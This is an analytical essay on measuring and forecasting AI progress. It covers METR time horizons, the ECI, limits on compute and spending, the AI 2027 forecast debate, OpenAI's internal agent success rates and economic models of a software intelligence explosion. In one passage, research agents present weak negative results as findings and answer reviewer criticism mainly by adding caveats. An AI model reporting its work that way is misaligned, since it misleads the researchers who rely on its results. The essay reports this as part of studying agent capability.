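Ho and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in training compute adds about the same number of points to capability on this scale. By their average estimate, producing the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 without better methods or data would have required a roughly 500-fold increase in compute. Fivefold growth in training compute would account for about half of the annual gain in frontier capability, and better methods and data would account for the rest. The estimated share from compute is about a third using only the LLaMA 3.1 family and nearly three fifths using only LLaMA 2.

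The best score on the ECI has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in many intermediate steps before answering. Epoch AI puts the rate for models without this kind of reasoning at 6 points a year. The best score rose by 13.4 points from OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and by another 16 points over the next thirteen months, to GPT-6 Astra. Both are rates of just under 15 points a year, so there is no sign of a further speed-up.

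The earlier speed-up is uncertain. Ho and colleagues found that progress nearly doubled in speed in April 2024, but when they tested their detection method on artificial data with no acceleration, it still reported one 38 per cent of the time on average. Many of the newer benchmarks also test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, at which reasoning models are particularly good, so some of the increase may come from a change in the tests. METR's time horizons began growing faster at about the same time, but they also depend on multi-step coding problems, so the two measures could share the same bias.

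The straight line on the ECI and the steady doubling of METR's time horizon are largely the same progress measured on different scales. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. The technology writer Naam applies this rule to the 80% horizon in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, though METR has found that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates. At 15 points a year, the rule gives three doublings a year, or one every four months. Ho and colleagues' conversion formula also gives about four months.

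The table shows an imaginary series of models that improves at exactly this rate, starting from a time horizon of 15 minutes. The last column is each model's score on a single benchmark with a difficulty of 145 ECI points.

| Time | ECI | Time horizon | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 130 | 15 minutes | 5% |
| 4 months | 135 | 30 minutes | 12% |
| 8 months | 140 | 1 hour | 27% |
| 12 months | 145 | 2 hours | 50% |
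| 16 months | 150 | 4 hours | 73% |
| 20 months | 155 | 8 hours | 88% |
| 24 months | 160 | 16 hours | 95% |

The same improvement in the models appears as a straight line in the ECI column, a doubling at every step in the horizon, and an S-curve in the benchmark score. Someone who watched only the benchmark would see progress speed up in the first year and slow down in the second, while someone who plotted the horizon on a linear axis would see an explosion in the last few months.

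"Capability doubles" has no meaning until someone names the scale. GPT-5's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete, was about 60 times GPT-4's. Its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is 19 per cent higher than GPT-4's. Before Epoch AI rescaled the index, Ho and colleagues scored GPT-5 at 2.65 and GPT-4 at 1.60, a difference of 66 per cent. Of these scales, only the time horizon has a true zero, so only its ratios are meaningful, and they compare task lengths.

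By METR's corrected figures, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4.9 hours and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 12 hours. If the horizon measured ability directly, the step between these two successive versions would be larger than all previous progress in AI, which would be strange. One possible explanation is that each equal increase in difficulty doubles the time a person needs. A model that improves by equal steps would then have a horizon that doubles at each step.

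The ECI's straight line doesn't settle the matter either, because the spacing between models depends on the assumption that scores on every benchmark rise along the same S-shaped curve. Epoch AI's claim that a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale rests on that assumption. The ECI and the horizon are more useful for comparing the speed of progress in different periods. As long as the conversion between them holds, a lasting acceleration would appear as a steeper line on the ECI and a shorter doubling time on the horizon.

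The conversion between ECI points and time horizons is only approximate. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 24 ECI points apart, and their 50% time horizons differ by 5.9 doublings, or about one doubling for every four points. At that rate, a gain of 15 points a year would double the horizon every 3.2 months.

### When the inputs grow more slowly

A steady doubling can depend on ever larger inputs, as it did in the semiconductor industry. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates how many researchers this took by dividing the industry's research spending by the wages of skilled workers. Between the early 1970s and 2014, the pace of doubling hardly changed, but the number of researchers rose more than 18-fold, an increase that a graph of transistor counts doesn't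 show.

By 2014, each researcher was contributing about an eighteenth as much to the growth rate as at the start. If the industry had gone back to its original number of researchers that year, and progress was proportional to their number, the next doubling would have taken about 36 years. Growth stayed steady because companies happened to hire enough additional researchers to offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

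The chip industry took about four decades to increase its research effort 18-fold, while AI developers increase frontier training compute by that factor in less than two years. Growth this fast will probably run into limits on money, chips and electricity sooner.

The effect of slower growth in training compute depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency improves, and estimates of that are disputed. Suppose that METR's horizon follows a power law in effective compute, and that the horizon doubles every four months while training compute grows fivefold a year. If efficiency grows threefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, or 3.9 doublings. If growth in training compute then slows to 2.5-fold a year, effective compute grows 7.5-fold, or 2.9 doublings, and the horizon's doubling time rises to 5.4 months. The table gives the doubling time in this and other cases.

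| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Training compute grows 5× a year | Training compute grows 2.5× a year | Training compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 4.0 months | 5.4 months | 9.9 months |
| 6× | 4.0 months | 5.0 months | 7.6 months |
| 60× | 4.0 months | 4.6 months | 5.6 months |

If efficiency improved 60-fold a year, computation would matter little and progress could continue without new chip purchases. If it improves threefold, halting purchases would make doublings take about two and a half times as long. The last column is probably optimistic, because researchers need computation for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. The table also assumes the inputs keep growing by a constant factor. If companies instead added the same amount of computation every year, the doubling time would keep getting longer.

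Growth in training compute may slow. Part of that growth has come from longer training runs, but very long runs become uneconomic because a competitor who starts later can use better chips and methods. Epoch AI puts the practical limit at about nine months and expects frontier developers to reach it around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. If run times stopped growing and nothing else changed, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of 5-fold.

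Chip supply sets another limit. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause between chip generations. Leading developers' computing power has grown faster than the total because they have taken a larger share of it. If a company started with a tenth of the world's computing power and grew its own fourfold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, it would need all of it in about five years. Epoch AI expects the top developers to capture a much larger share within a few years, after which they could grow only about as fast as total production.

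To increase chip production faster, companies would have to spend more, and spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year. If the computing power that a dollar buys keeps growing 1.5-fold each year, even maintaining 2.5-fold annual growth in the total computing power sold would require spending to rise about 1.7-fold a year. In three years, that would turn $1 trillion into nearly $5 trillion. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of that year. As a group, they would then have to borrow, draw on savings or raise money from investors.

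Power and construction respond slowly to demand. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. Meta's Hyperion, the largest site on Epoch AI's list of future data centres, should reach the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. If no other site overtakes it, the record for a single site will have doubled about every eleven months since November 2026, compared with every seven months before. This is weak evidence of a slowdown, because companies can finish early or expand existing sites. Epoch AI expects the main trends in training compute and cost to continue until 2030.

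Progress may also slow before growth in total computation does, if reinforcement learning gave AI only a temporary boost after 2024. Suppose reinforcement learning starts at 1 per cent of a training budget that grows fivefold a year, and the company increases this share tenfold each year. Spending on reinforcement learning then grows 50-fold a year for two years, until it takes up the whole budget. After that, it can grow only fivefold a year. If capability depended mainly on reinforcement learning, progress would slow by more than half, even though the total budget was growing as fast as before.

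*METR Time Horizons* calculates that two years of doubling every 3.5 months would produce a horizon about ten times as long as two years of doubling every seven months. Such a burst would therefore put AI about two years ahead of its old trend, and growth would then continue at the old pace. The post also mentions Ord's argument that recent gains came mainly from giving models more computation when they answer questions. That source of progress could run out, because its share of the budget can't rise forever either.

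The burst also suggests that AI progress depends less on total computation than people had thought. Developers gained about two extra years of progress without increasing total computation any faster than before. If they find other neglected methods that they can scale up with little extra computation, more bursts might follow.

The post predicted that the slowdown would begin in 2026, and in February one reader thought it was already visible in METR's 80% time horizons, which seemed to have returned to their older, slower growth after o3. But the burst has at least lasted longer than its sceptics expected. The ECI continued to rise at just under 15 points a year until September, and METR's November results implied that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

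Rising spending may explain part of the growth in AI capability. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on computation is tripling each year and Anthropic's is quadrupling. It reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's recent acceleration. Nobody has yet observed how fast frontier models improve when spending on them stops growing exponentially.

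## How far the task-length trend can be carried forward

If companies keep multiplying their inputs and the horizon keeps doubling every four months, a model that can do 40-hour tasks today will be followed in two years by one that can do tasks of about 2,560 hours, well over a year of full-time work. Whether that is a sensible forecast depends partly on why models fail more often on longer tasks.

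### Errors that add up

One simple explanation is that a longer task offers more chances to go wrong. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a model fails at a constant rate for every minute that the task would take a person. Its probability of success on a task of length t is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% horizon. The horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive element. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds on half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. The error rate per minute is ln 2/h, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon.

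If Ord is right, when the horizon doubles every seven months, the error rate halves every seven months. Horizons at all success rates should also grow at the same pace, as Kwa and colleagues found for 50% and 80%. If h is the 50% horizon, the horizon at success rate p is h · log₂(1/p), which is 0.32h for 80% and about h/69 for 99%. Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten. At seven months per doubling, models would therefore reach a given horizon about two years later for each added nine.

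Ord checked the ratio of 0.32 against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in his data, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. He considered this close enough given the noise. He also drew his curves over METR's logistic ones and judged that his fitted the data about as well overall, with one adjustable parameter instead of two.

Claude Opus 4.5 fits a constant error rate much worse. METR's original estimates of its time horizon, made before the 2026 revisions, were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.09. With a constant error rate, the 80% horizon would have been 93 minutes. The logistic curve needs a slope β of about 0.58 to pass through both of METR's values. The table compares the two curves.

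| Task length | Success with a constant error rate | Success on the logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 99% | 91% |
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 3% | 28% |

The model did worse on short tasks than a constant error rate predicts, and better on long ones. A constant error rate and the logistic curve give very different horizons at high success rates. The 99% horizon would be about four minutes under the first and about seven seconds under the second. Kwa and colleagues say their dataset is too small to measure horizons even at 95%, so nobody knows which estimate is closer.

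Some of the misfit comes from the penalty that METR's fitting procedure still had at the time, and some from odd failures on easy tasks. Excluding those failures raised the ratio for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 0.1 to nearly 0.25, still below 0.32.

One interpretation of the remaining gap is that the error rate falls as a task goes on. A model that has survived the first hour has probably understood the problem, so its second hour is safer. Ord came round to this view in 2026, according to Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. People seem to show the same pattern more strongly. METR's contractors succeeded on about half of tasks of an hour and a half, and on more than a fifth of tasks of 12 hours, where a constant error rate would leave 0.4 per cent. (Ord's paper gives 6 per cent for this, which is a slip, but the correct number makes his point stronger.)

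Zhao shows that the curve is no evidence for this interpretation, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same shape. Suppose the model has a half-life of 32 hours on half of all tasks and one hour on the other half, with a constant error rate on each task. Even so, the 50% horizon over the whole set is 3.7 hours and the 80% horizon is 42 minutes, a ratio of 0.19. The model fails some of the hard tasks even when they are short, and it still completes many of the easy ones when they are long. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

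Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. With a constant error rate, succeeding four times in a row on a task is as likely as succeeding once on a task four times as long. This holds even if tasks differ in difficulty, as long as the mix of difficulty is the same at every length. The horizon for four successes in a row should therefore be four times shorter than the ordinary one. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data that found it only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. Another analysis found that a model's runs on a task all had the same result in 83 per cent of cases, compared with the 60 per cent or so expected if the runs were independent.

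So a given model tends to either succeed or fail consistently at a given task, and luck along the way matters less than Ord's original account implies. Zhao's estimates for five frontier models on METR's first suite suggest that error rates rise during a task, though on the newer suite the result depends on how METR obtained the human completion times. Zhao also allows for a more mundane explanation, that human working time is a loose measure of how hard a task is for a model.

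What it takes to double the horizon depends on why models fail. If failures were random slips, developers could extend the horizon by making models more careful at everything. If a model fails because some tasks require things it can't do, developers have to teach it those things, and the rate at which models learned such things in the past is the only reason to expect the next doubling on schedule.

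### The argument for an upward bend

Some forecasters expect the horizon to grow faster than exponentially even without help from AI in research. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, makes the best-known case for this. It argues that each doubling is easier than the last. Going from one-day to two-day tasks may require a model to learn planning and how to recover from mistakes, but a model that can run a one-month project needs few new skills to run a two-month one.

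They also argue that if AI is ever going to match experts on tasks of every length, its horizon must at some point stop following an exponential curve and become infinite at a finite date. A system that matches experts at every length has no length at which its success rate drops below half, so its horizon is infinite, and an exponential curve never becomes infinite.

The error-rate model offers a mechanism for this. If a model makes one serious mistake per hour of task length and fails to repair half of them, its 50% horizon is 1.4 hours. If it fails to repair a tenth, the horizon is about 7 hours, and if it fails to repair a hundredth, 69 hours. If the unrepaired share falls from 50% by ten percentage points a year, the horizon becomes infinite in five years. If the share instead halves every year, the horizon doubles every year but always stays finite. METR's data up to early 2025 look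 more like the halving.

The argument from the end point is valid, but it doesn't show when the trend will bend upward. The horizon could double steadily for decades and depart from the trend only at the very end, when it is longer than a human career. The argument also depends on whom the system has to match. The people in METR's study had a 50% horizon of about an hour and a half, partly because many gave up or ran out of time, so a system that only equalled them would have a finite horizon too. To have an infinite horizon, it would need to match an expert who always eventually succeeds.

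AI 2027's forecasters gave roughly 40 per cent probability to an exponential path and another 40 per cent to a superexponential one in which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last. If the first doubling takes a time T and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, then n doublings take

T · (1 − r^n)/(1 − r)

When r is below 1, this sum never exceeds T/(1 − r), and the formula gives an infinite horizon at that time. With T at four months and r at 0.9, that is 40 months. The starting horizon doesn't appear in the expression, so for the same T and r, a model that could only do one-second tasks would reach an infinite horizon on the same date as one that could do week-long tasks. This is a reason to be suspicious of applying the formula far from the data.

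Much of the forecast depends on r. The forecasters wanted to predict when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning a system that does the coding work of AI research far faster and more cheaply than people. Nikola Jurkovic thought such a system would need an 80% horizon of about a month and a half. Eli Lifland thought it would need a horizon of ten years, to allow for the difference between METR's tasks and real work. The table starts from the forecast's 80% horizon of 15 minutes, assumes the first doubling takes four months, and counts a year as 2,000 working hours.

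| Each doubling takes | Months to a horizon of 1.5 months | Months to a horizon of 10 years | Months to an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% longer than the last | 50 | 97 | never |
| the same time | 40 | 65 | never |
| 5% less than the last | 32 | 45 | 80 |
| 10% less than the last | 26 | 33 | 40 |

For Lifland's threshold, the waiting time ranges from under three years to eight, even though a year of data would barely distinguish the paths.

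In June 2025, titotal, a physicist who blogs under that name, published a long critique of the forecast and its code. Titotal's main complaint is that the forecasters chose the shape of the curve based on an argument and did little to check it against data. Infinitely many curves are superexponential. Titotal drew two that fit METR's data very closely, each with three adjustable parameters. By 2030, one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

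In the critique, titotal also objects to the inputs. Every simulation started from a horizon of exactly 15 minutes, despite METR's wide error bars, and the forecasters used the recent doubling time, while titotal would have used the long-run one. Moore's law has also had fast stretches that didn't last. The written description of the model didn't match the code in places.

Lifland read the critique before publication, agreed with some of it and promised changes to the write-up, but disagreed about method. He had already released an updated model that addressed a few of the objections. The group had never claimed 2027 as its median year for superhuman AI, only as a plausible one. In December 2025, it replaced the forecast with a new model, in which users can set how much easier or harder each doubling gets. When one reader set this parameter to 1, so that the horizon grew exponentially with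 effective training compute, the predicted arrival of an automated coder moved to 2042.

Titotal is right that the upward bend was an assumption, but so is extending a straight line through METR's points to horizons of years, where nobody has data.

Results since then have supported each side in turn. In spring 2025, Astral Codex Ten, the blog of AI 2027 co-author Scott Alexander, reported that OpenAI's newest models were on the faster curve. In August, GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (2025) pointed out that AI 2027's superexponential line required four hours by the end of the year. At the end of the year, Claude Opus 4.5 was at 27 minutes, more than three doublings short.

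Naam puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, at four hours, so progress had caught up to within a few months of the line. This supports the superexponential less than it appears to, because METR had changed both its tasks and its fitting procedure in between, and its November result of one doubling every 3.6 months does not show the doubling time continuing to shrink. The AI Futures Project revised its timelines again that month, as Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports, but it did so because of METR's investigation of Anthropic. Evidence about the pace of research had become more important to the forecast than the shape of this curve.

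### What the tasks leave out

Even a correct extrapolation of the task-length trend would apply only to tasks like METR's. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, a response to the original study, describes them as tidy, isolated projects. The instructions are meant to be unambiguous, a program scores the result, and the work doesn't involve colleagues. On METR's 0-to-16 scale of messiness, the longer tasks averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

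Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model in the original study succeeded on more than 30 per cent of the messier half of the tasks, and argues that this should have been the headline. That goes too far, because messier tasks may also be longer, and Kwa and colleagues found that horizons grew at a similar rate on both halves. But even the messier tasks scored no more than 8 out of 16 for messiness, so the similar growth rates can't show how models would improve at tasks that score higher, which include most research.

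The 50% success threshold has attracted even more criticism. After some claimed that Claude Mythos Preview had "broken" METR's graph, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the test still had plenty of headroom at 80% or 95% success. He also argued that a graph of 50% success is no guide to reliability, which he considers the main weakness of generative AI. He added that software engineers may oversee projects for months or years, so even a perfect score on two-day tasks would leave much of the job untested.

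Requiring a higher success rate delays the dates but doesn't necessarily change the trend. If the 80% horizon is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon and doubles every four months, it reaches any given length eight to ten months later. For the 99% horizon, the delay is about two years with a constant error rate, and nearly four years on the logistic curve for Claude Opus 4.5. Marcus's objection is therefore strongest for work that needs very high reliability, where the delay is longer and less certain.

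Research needs less reliability from AI when the output is easy to check. A reader of Marcus's article observes that a 50% success rate is very useful to a researcher who can review the output and discard the failures, but disastrous for a company that sends it straight to customers. Many AI research experiments can be checked quickly, for example by seeing whether a model trains faster. Retrying is of limited help, though, because a model that fails a task once usually fails it every time.

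METR's human times come from contractors who were new to the code, whereas an AI company would compare an agent with its own staff. If an expert needs only a tenth of the recorded time, a 40-hour horizon corresponds to four hours of the expert's work. This would delay every milestone but leave the doubling time unchanged.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much errors in these times matter. The analysis treated each task's length as uncertain. Counting people who had failed the tasks raised horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people changed them by a factor of 2.3. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. METR may also have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people, a possible bias that remains untested. If it did, the recorded lengths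 of those tasks are too short, and the true horizon has grown faster than the published one.

### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

Evidence from real work has also been available since September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) used an AI classifier to judge whether coding agents succeeded at tasks from the company's own researchers, and grouped the tasks by how long they would have taken a person. It left out sessions whose outcome was unclear. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once.

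A November update, also titled *Research acceleration*, counts tasks that agents completed on their own. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

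Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, from the same month, compares these data with METR's trend. He calculates that OpenAI's agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes. Google published a similar chart for a single period when it released Gemini 4 Argon, and from it he calculates about nine minutes. Predictions of the 80% horizon from the models' ECI scores are roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times as long as his figure, and six hours for Google, 41 times as long. AI 2027's original scenario was more than 100 times too high.

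The 16-minute figure already includes an adjustment in the agents' favour. Naam raised the success rates to allow for failures that weren't the model's fault, where the task was ambiguous or impossible or the agent's tools broke. He says the size of this correction makes little difference to his conclusions.

OpenAI's published percentages allow a rough check. Suppose that two-to-four-hour tasks typically take 2.8 hours and four-to-eight-hour tasks typically take 5.7 hours. Fitting METR's logistic curve through the two success rates for each month gives the following horizons.

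| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | about a year and a half |

The agreement with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, because his figure is adjusted and this one isn't, and because the curve has to be extended from tasks of hours to tasks of minutes. The contrast between the rows is more interesting, since agents got much better at long tasks while the length of task they could do reliably hardly changed. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. At 50%, though, the doubling time in OpenAI's data is not much longer than METR's. Any argument from these reports that real-world progress is slow or fast therefore needs to state which success rate it uses.

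Neither growth rate is very reliable, because researchers choose which tasks to give the agents. As agents improve, researchers may give them harder and vaguer work, which would hide some of the improvement. Researchers may also learn to pick tasks that agents are good at, which would exaggerate it. OpenAI warned that changes in what its researchers delegate might explain part of the increase, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports.

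The size of the gap is easier to explain than its growth. By METR's figures, newcomers take 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If OpenAI's time estimates describe its own staff, adjusting for that difference would reduce a 33-fold gap to between two- and sevenfold. Messier instructions and stricter judgements of success could account for the rest. Naam acknowledges that METR and AI 2027 had both warned that benchmark times might differ greatly from real ones, but he points out that the expected gap was at most about tenfold.

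In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania has since used Naam's chart to answer a critic who extrapolated METR's trend to very short timelines. The data support him against anyone who thinks a 40-hour horizon means that an agent can replace a researcher for a week. They are weaker evidence against rapid growth, because even a 33-fold gap is only about five doublings. At four months per doubling, that is a delay of about 20 months, provided that performance on real work eventually grows as fast as performance on the benchmark.

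### Agents given unpublished research questions

OpenAI's figures mostly describe pieces of a research project. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents whole research questions. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. For each question, an agent had six days to write a paper, with $3,000 of model usage, extra money for computation and full access to the web. The original authors then graded the result as if they were reviewing it for the conference.

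Both authors confidently rejected the agent's paper, one giving it 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had completed all the engineering without help, understood the questions, and proposed directions much like those of the original papers. But they tested their hypotheses on small datasets they had invented or picked by hand, and presented weak negative results as findings.

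The agents' logs show poor judgement about how to use their time. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. They asked AI reviewers for feedback dozens of times, and no review recommended acceptance. The reviewers raised many of the problems the human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to the text. They finished with hours to spare and more than half of their budget for model usage unspent. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex software ended much the same way.

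Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge all this, but reply that the papers were bad enough to leave little room for doubt. Conference reviewing is inconsistent for borderline papers, and when two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of them. But scores of 1 and 2 out of 6 are well below the borderline.

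The rejections don't contradict METR's trend. The original authors had worked on their questions for months. For a model with a horizon of 16 hours and a slope β of 0.6, the logistic curve gives a success rate of about 11 per cent on a 500-hour task, so two failures in two attempts were likely. The way the agents failed is better evidence. Small errors building up over a long project would be expected to produce broken code or a result that failed near the end. But the code worked, and the agents went wrong within hours by settling for too little. More time would probably not have helped, since they didn't use the time they had.

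Newer models may have better judgement. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment with Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, among others. However, METR found a similar weakness in its November tests. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such work than to coding or mathematics, because no program can quickly check the answer. Judgement could therefore improve more slowly than the horizon.

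Infobae reports that the OpenAI researchers who worked on the first stage of training for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with all the central ideas they identified. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex. One said the main idea was their own but only worked well after Codex suggested a change. Those who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited every idea to people. Some researchers complained that agents lack taste and produce sloppy work, while another had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for much longer.

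## When feedback turns steady doubling into an explosion

AI companies have so far increased their research effort mostly by hiring people and buying chips. If AI systems did the research, the effort would also grow whenever the software improved, because better software lets the same chips do more research. Economists' standard model of research-driven growth shows when this feedback makes each doubling quicker than the last, and when the doublings slow down despite it.

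### The growth model

Let A be the level of AI software, measured by its algorithmic efficiency. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of an AI system. Let E be all the research effort that has gone into the software so far, counted for example in researcher-months. The model assumes that each doubling of E doubles A a fixed number of times, r:

A = c · E^r

Here c is a constant and r is the returns to research. For A to double, E must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Total past effort must therefore quadruple if r is 0.5, double if r is 1, and grow by 41 per cent if r is 2. Whatever r is, each doubling takes more effort than the one before, because researchers find the easier ideas first.

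If R is the research effort per month, E grows at the relative rate R/E, and A grows r times as fast. Since E is proportional to A^(1/r), this gives

growth rate of A = k · R / A^(1/r)

where k is another constant. More research raises the growth rate, and past progress lowers it.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives several reasons for using this formula. It fits a world in which each idea improves software by some percentage while new ideas become harder to find. The wider economy also seems to behave this way, since research effort grew exponentially during the twentieth century while income per person grew at a slower, roughly constant rate. Forethought concedes that most of the evidence is indirect and that the formula is one of the more likely sources of error in its analysis.

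Because A measures efficiency, the model strictly speaking describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour. Ord considers the model something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also make their successors more intelligent. Forethought tries to include such gains by counting any improvement as a doubling if it raises AI's total output of mental work as much as doubling the number of copies would.

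### Three sources of research effort

If research effort stays fixed, E grows by the same amount every month. Each doubling of A needs 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last, so it takes 2^(1/r) times as long, and growth slows at any value of r.

If effort grows exponentially for outside reasons, such as rising budgets, E soon grows at the same rate. The doubling time of A is then constant and equals the doubling time of effort divided by r. AI has followed this pattern in the past, and so did the chip industry, which sustained Moore's law by employing more and more researchers.

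If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, effort is proportional to A. Each doubling still needs 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, but twice as many AI researchers are now available to do it. It therefore takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. This ratio is 2 when r is 0.5, 1 when r is 1, and about 0.71 when r is 2.

The table gives the first three doubling times in months, assuming that the first is seven. (Seven months is METR's doubling time for task length, which is a different quantity from A and serves only as a familiar number.)

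| Research effort | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 7, 28, 112 | 7, 14, 28 | 7, 9.9, 14 |
| Grows exponentially from outside | 7, 7, 7 | 7, 7, 7 | 7, 7, 7 |
| Proportional to A | 7, 14, 28 | 7, 7, 7 | 7, 4.9, 3.5 |

In the middle row, all three values of r produce the same straight line on a logarithmic plot. To produce that line, research effort has to double every 3.5 months if r is 0.5, every seven months if r is 1, and every 14 months if r is 2. So we can't tell from a steady doubling driven by outside inputs whether r is above or below 1. We also have to measure the growth of research effort and divide the growth of software by it.

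Until AI takes over the research, A doubles every seven months in both cases, so watching A alone can't tell them apart. After that, effort doubles whenever A does, which is every seven months at first. If r is 2, effort used to double every 14 months, so it now grows faster and progress speeds up. If r is 0.5, effort used to double every 3.5 months, so it now grows more slowly and progress slows down.

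This comparison assumes that the AI researchers initially produce as much in total as the people they replace. Forethought expects them to produce far more, which would make progress jump to a faster pace at the handover. It roughly estimates that software might go from doubling every six months to every month or two. Such a jump can happen on either side of the threshold, and r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down afterwards.

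### What the threshold means

Forethought illustrates the threshold with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can now run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer because the number of papers needed triples while the number of researchers only doubles. In a second version, each doubling takes only 50 per cent more papers than the last, so the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.125 months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into eight months. The first version corresponds to an r of 0.63 and the second to an r of 1.7.

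In the table's example with r equal to 2, the sum of all the doubling times is 7/(1 − 0.707), or about 24 months. The exact solution is

A(t) = A0 / (1 − t/T)², with T ≈ 24 months

This growth is hyperbolic. The formula for A becomes infinite after 24 months, a date called its vertical asymptote. A quadruples whenever the time left before that date halves, so it reaches four times its starting level after 12 months, 16 times after 18 and 64 times after 21. If ideas never became harder to find, each doubling would take half as long as the last, and the asymptote would come after 14 months.

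Human history may contain an example of this kind of feedback. As Ord recounts, the economist Michael Kremer found that, over the last million years, the human population's percentage growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size. More people had more ideas, and better technology supported more people. A hyperbola describes such growth well, but the growth rate has been falling since the 1960s.

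Whether r is above or below 1 determines the long-run outcome, but values close to 1 produce similar growth at first. Suppose AI does all the research and the first doubling takes seven months. Five doublings then take 41 months if r is 0.9, 35 months if it is 1, and 31 months if it is 1.1. At 0.9, each doubling takes longer than the one before. At 1.1, growth reaches a vertical asymptote, but only after nine and a half years. The uncertainty in estimates of r is much larger than the differences between these three values.

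Progress can be fast even below the threshold. In another of Forethought's examples, software is doubling every month when AI takes over, and r is 0.7. Each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in the first ten months. If r were 3 instead, the second doubling would take 19 days and the fifth less than five, and growth would reach its asymptote in under three months.

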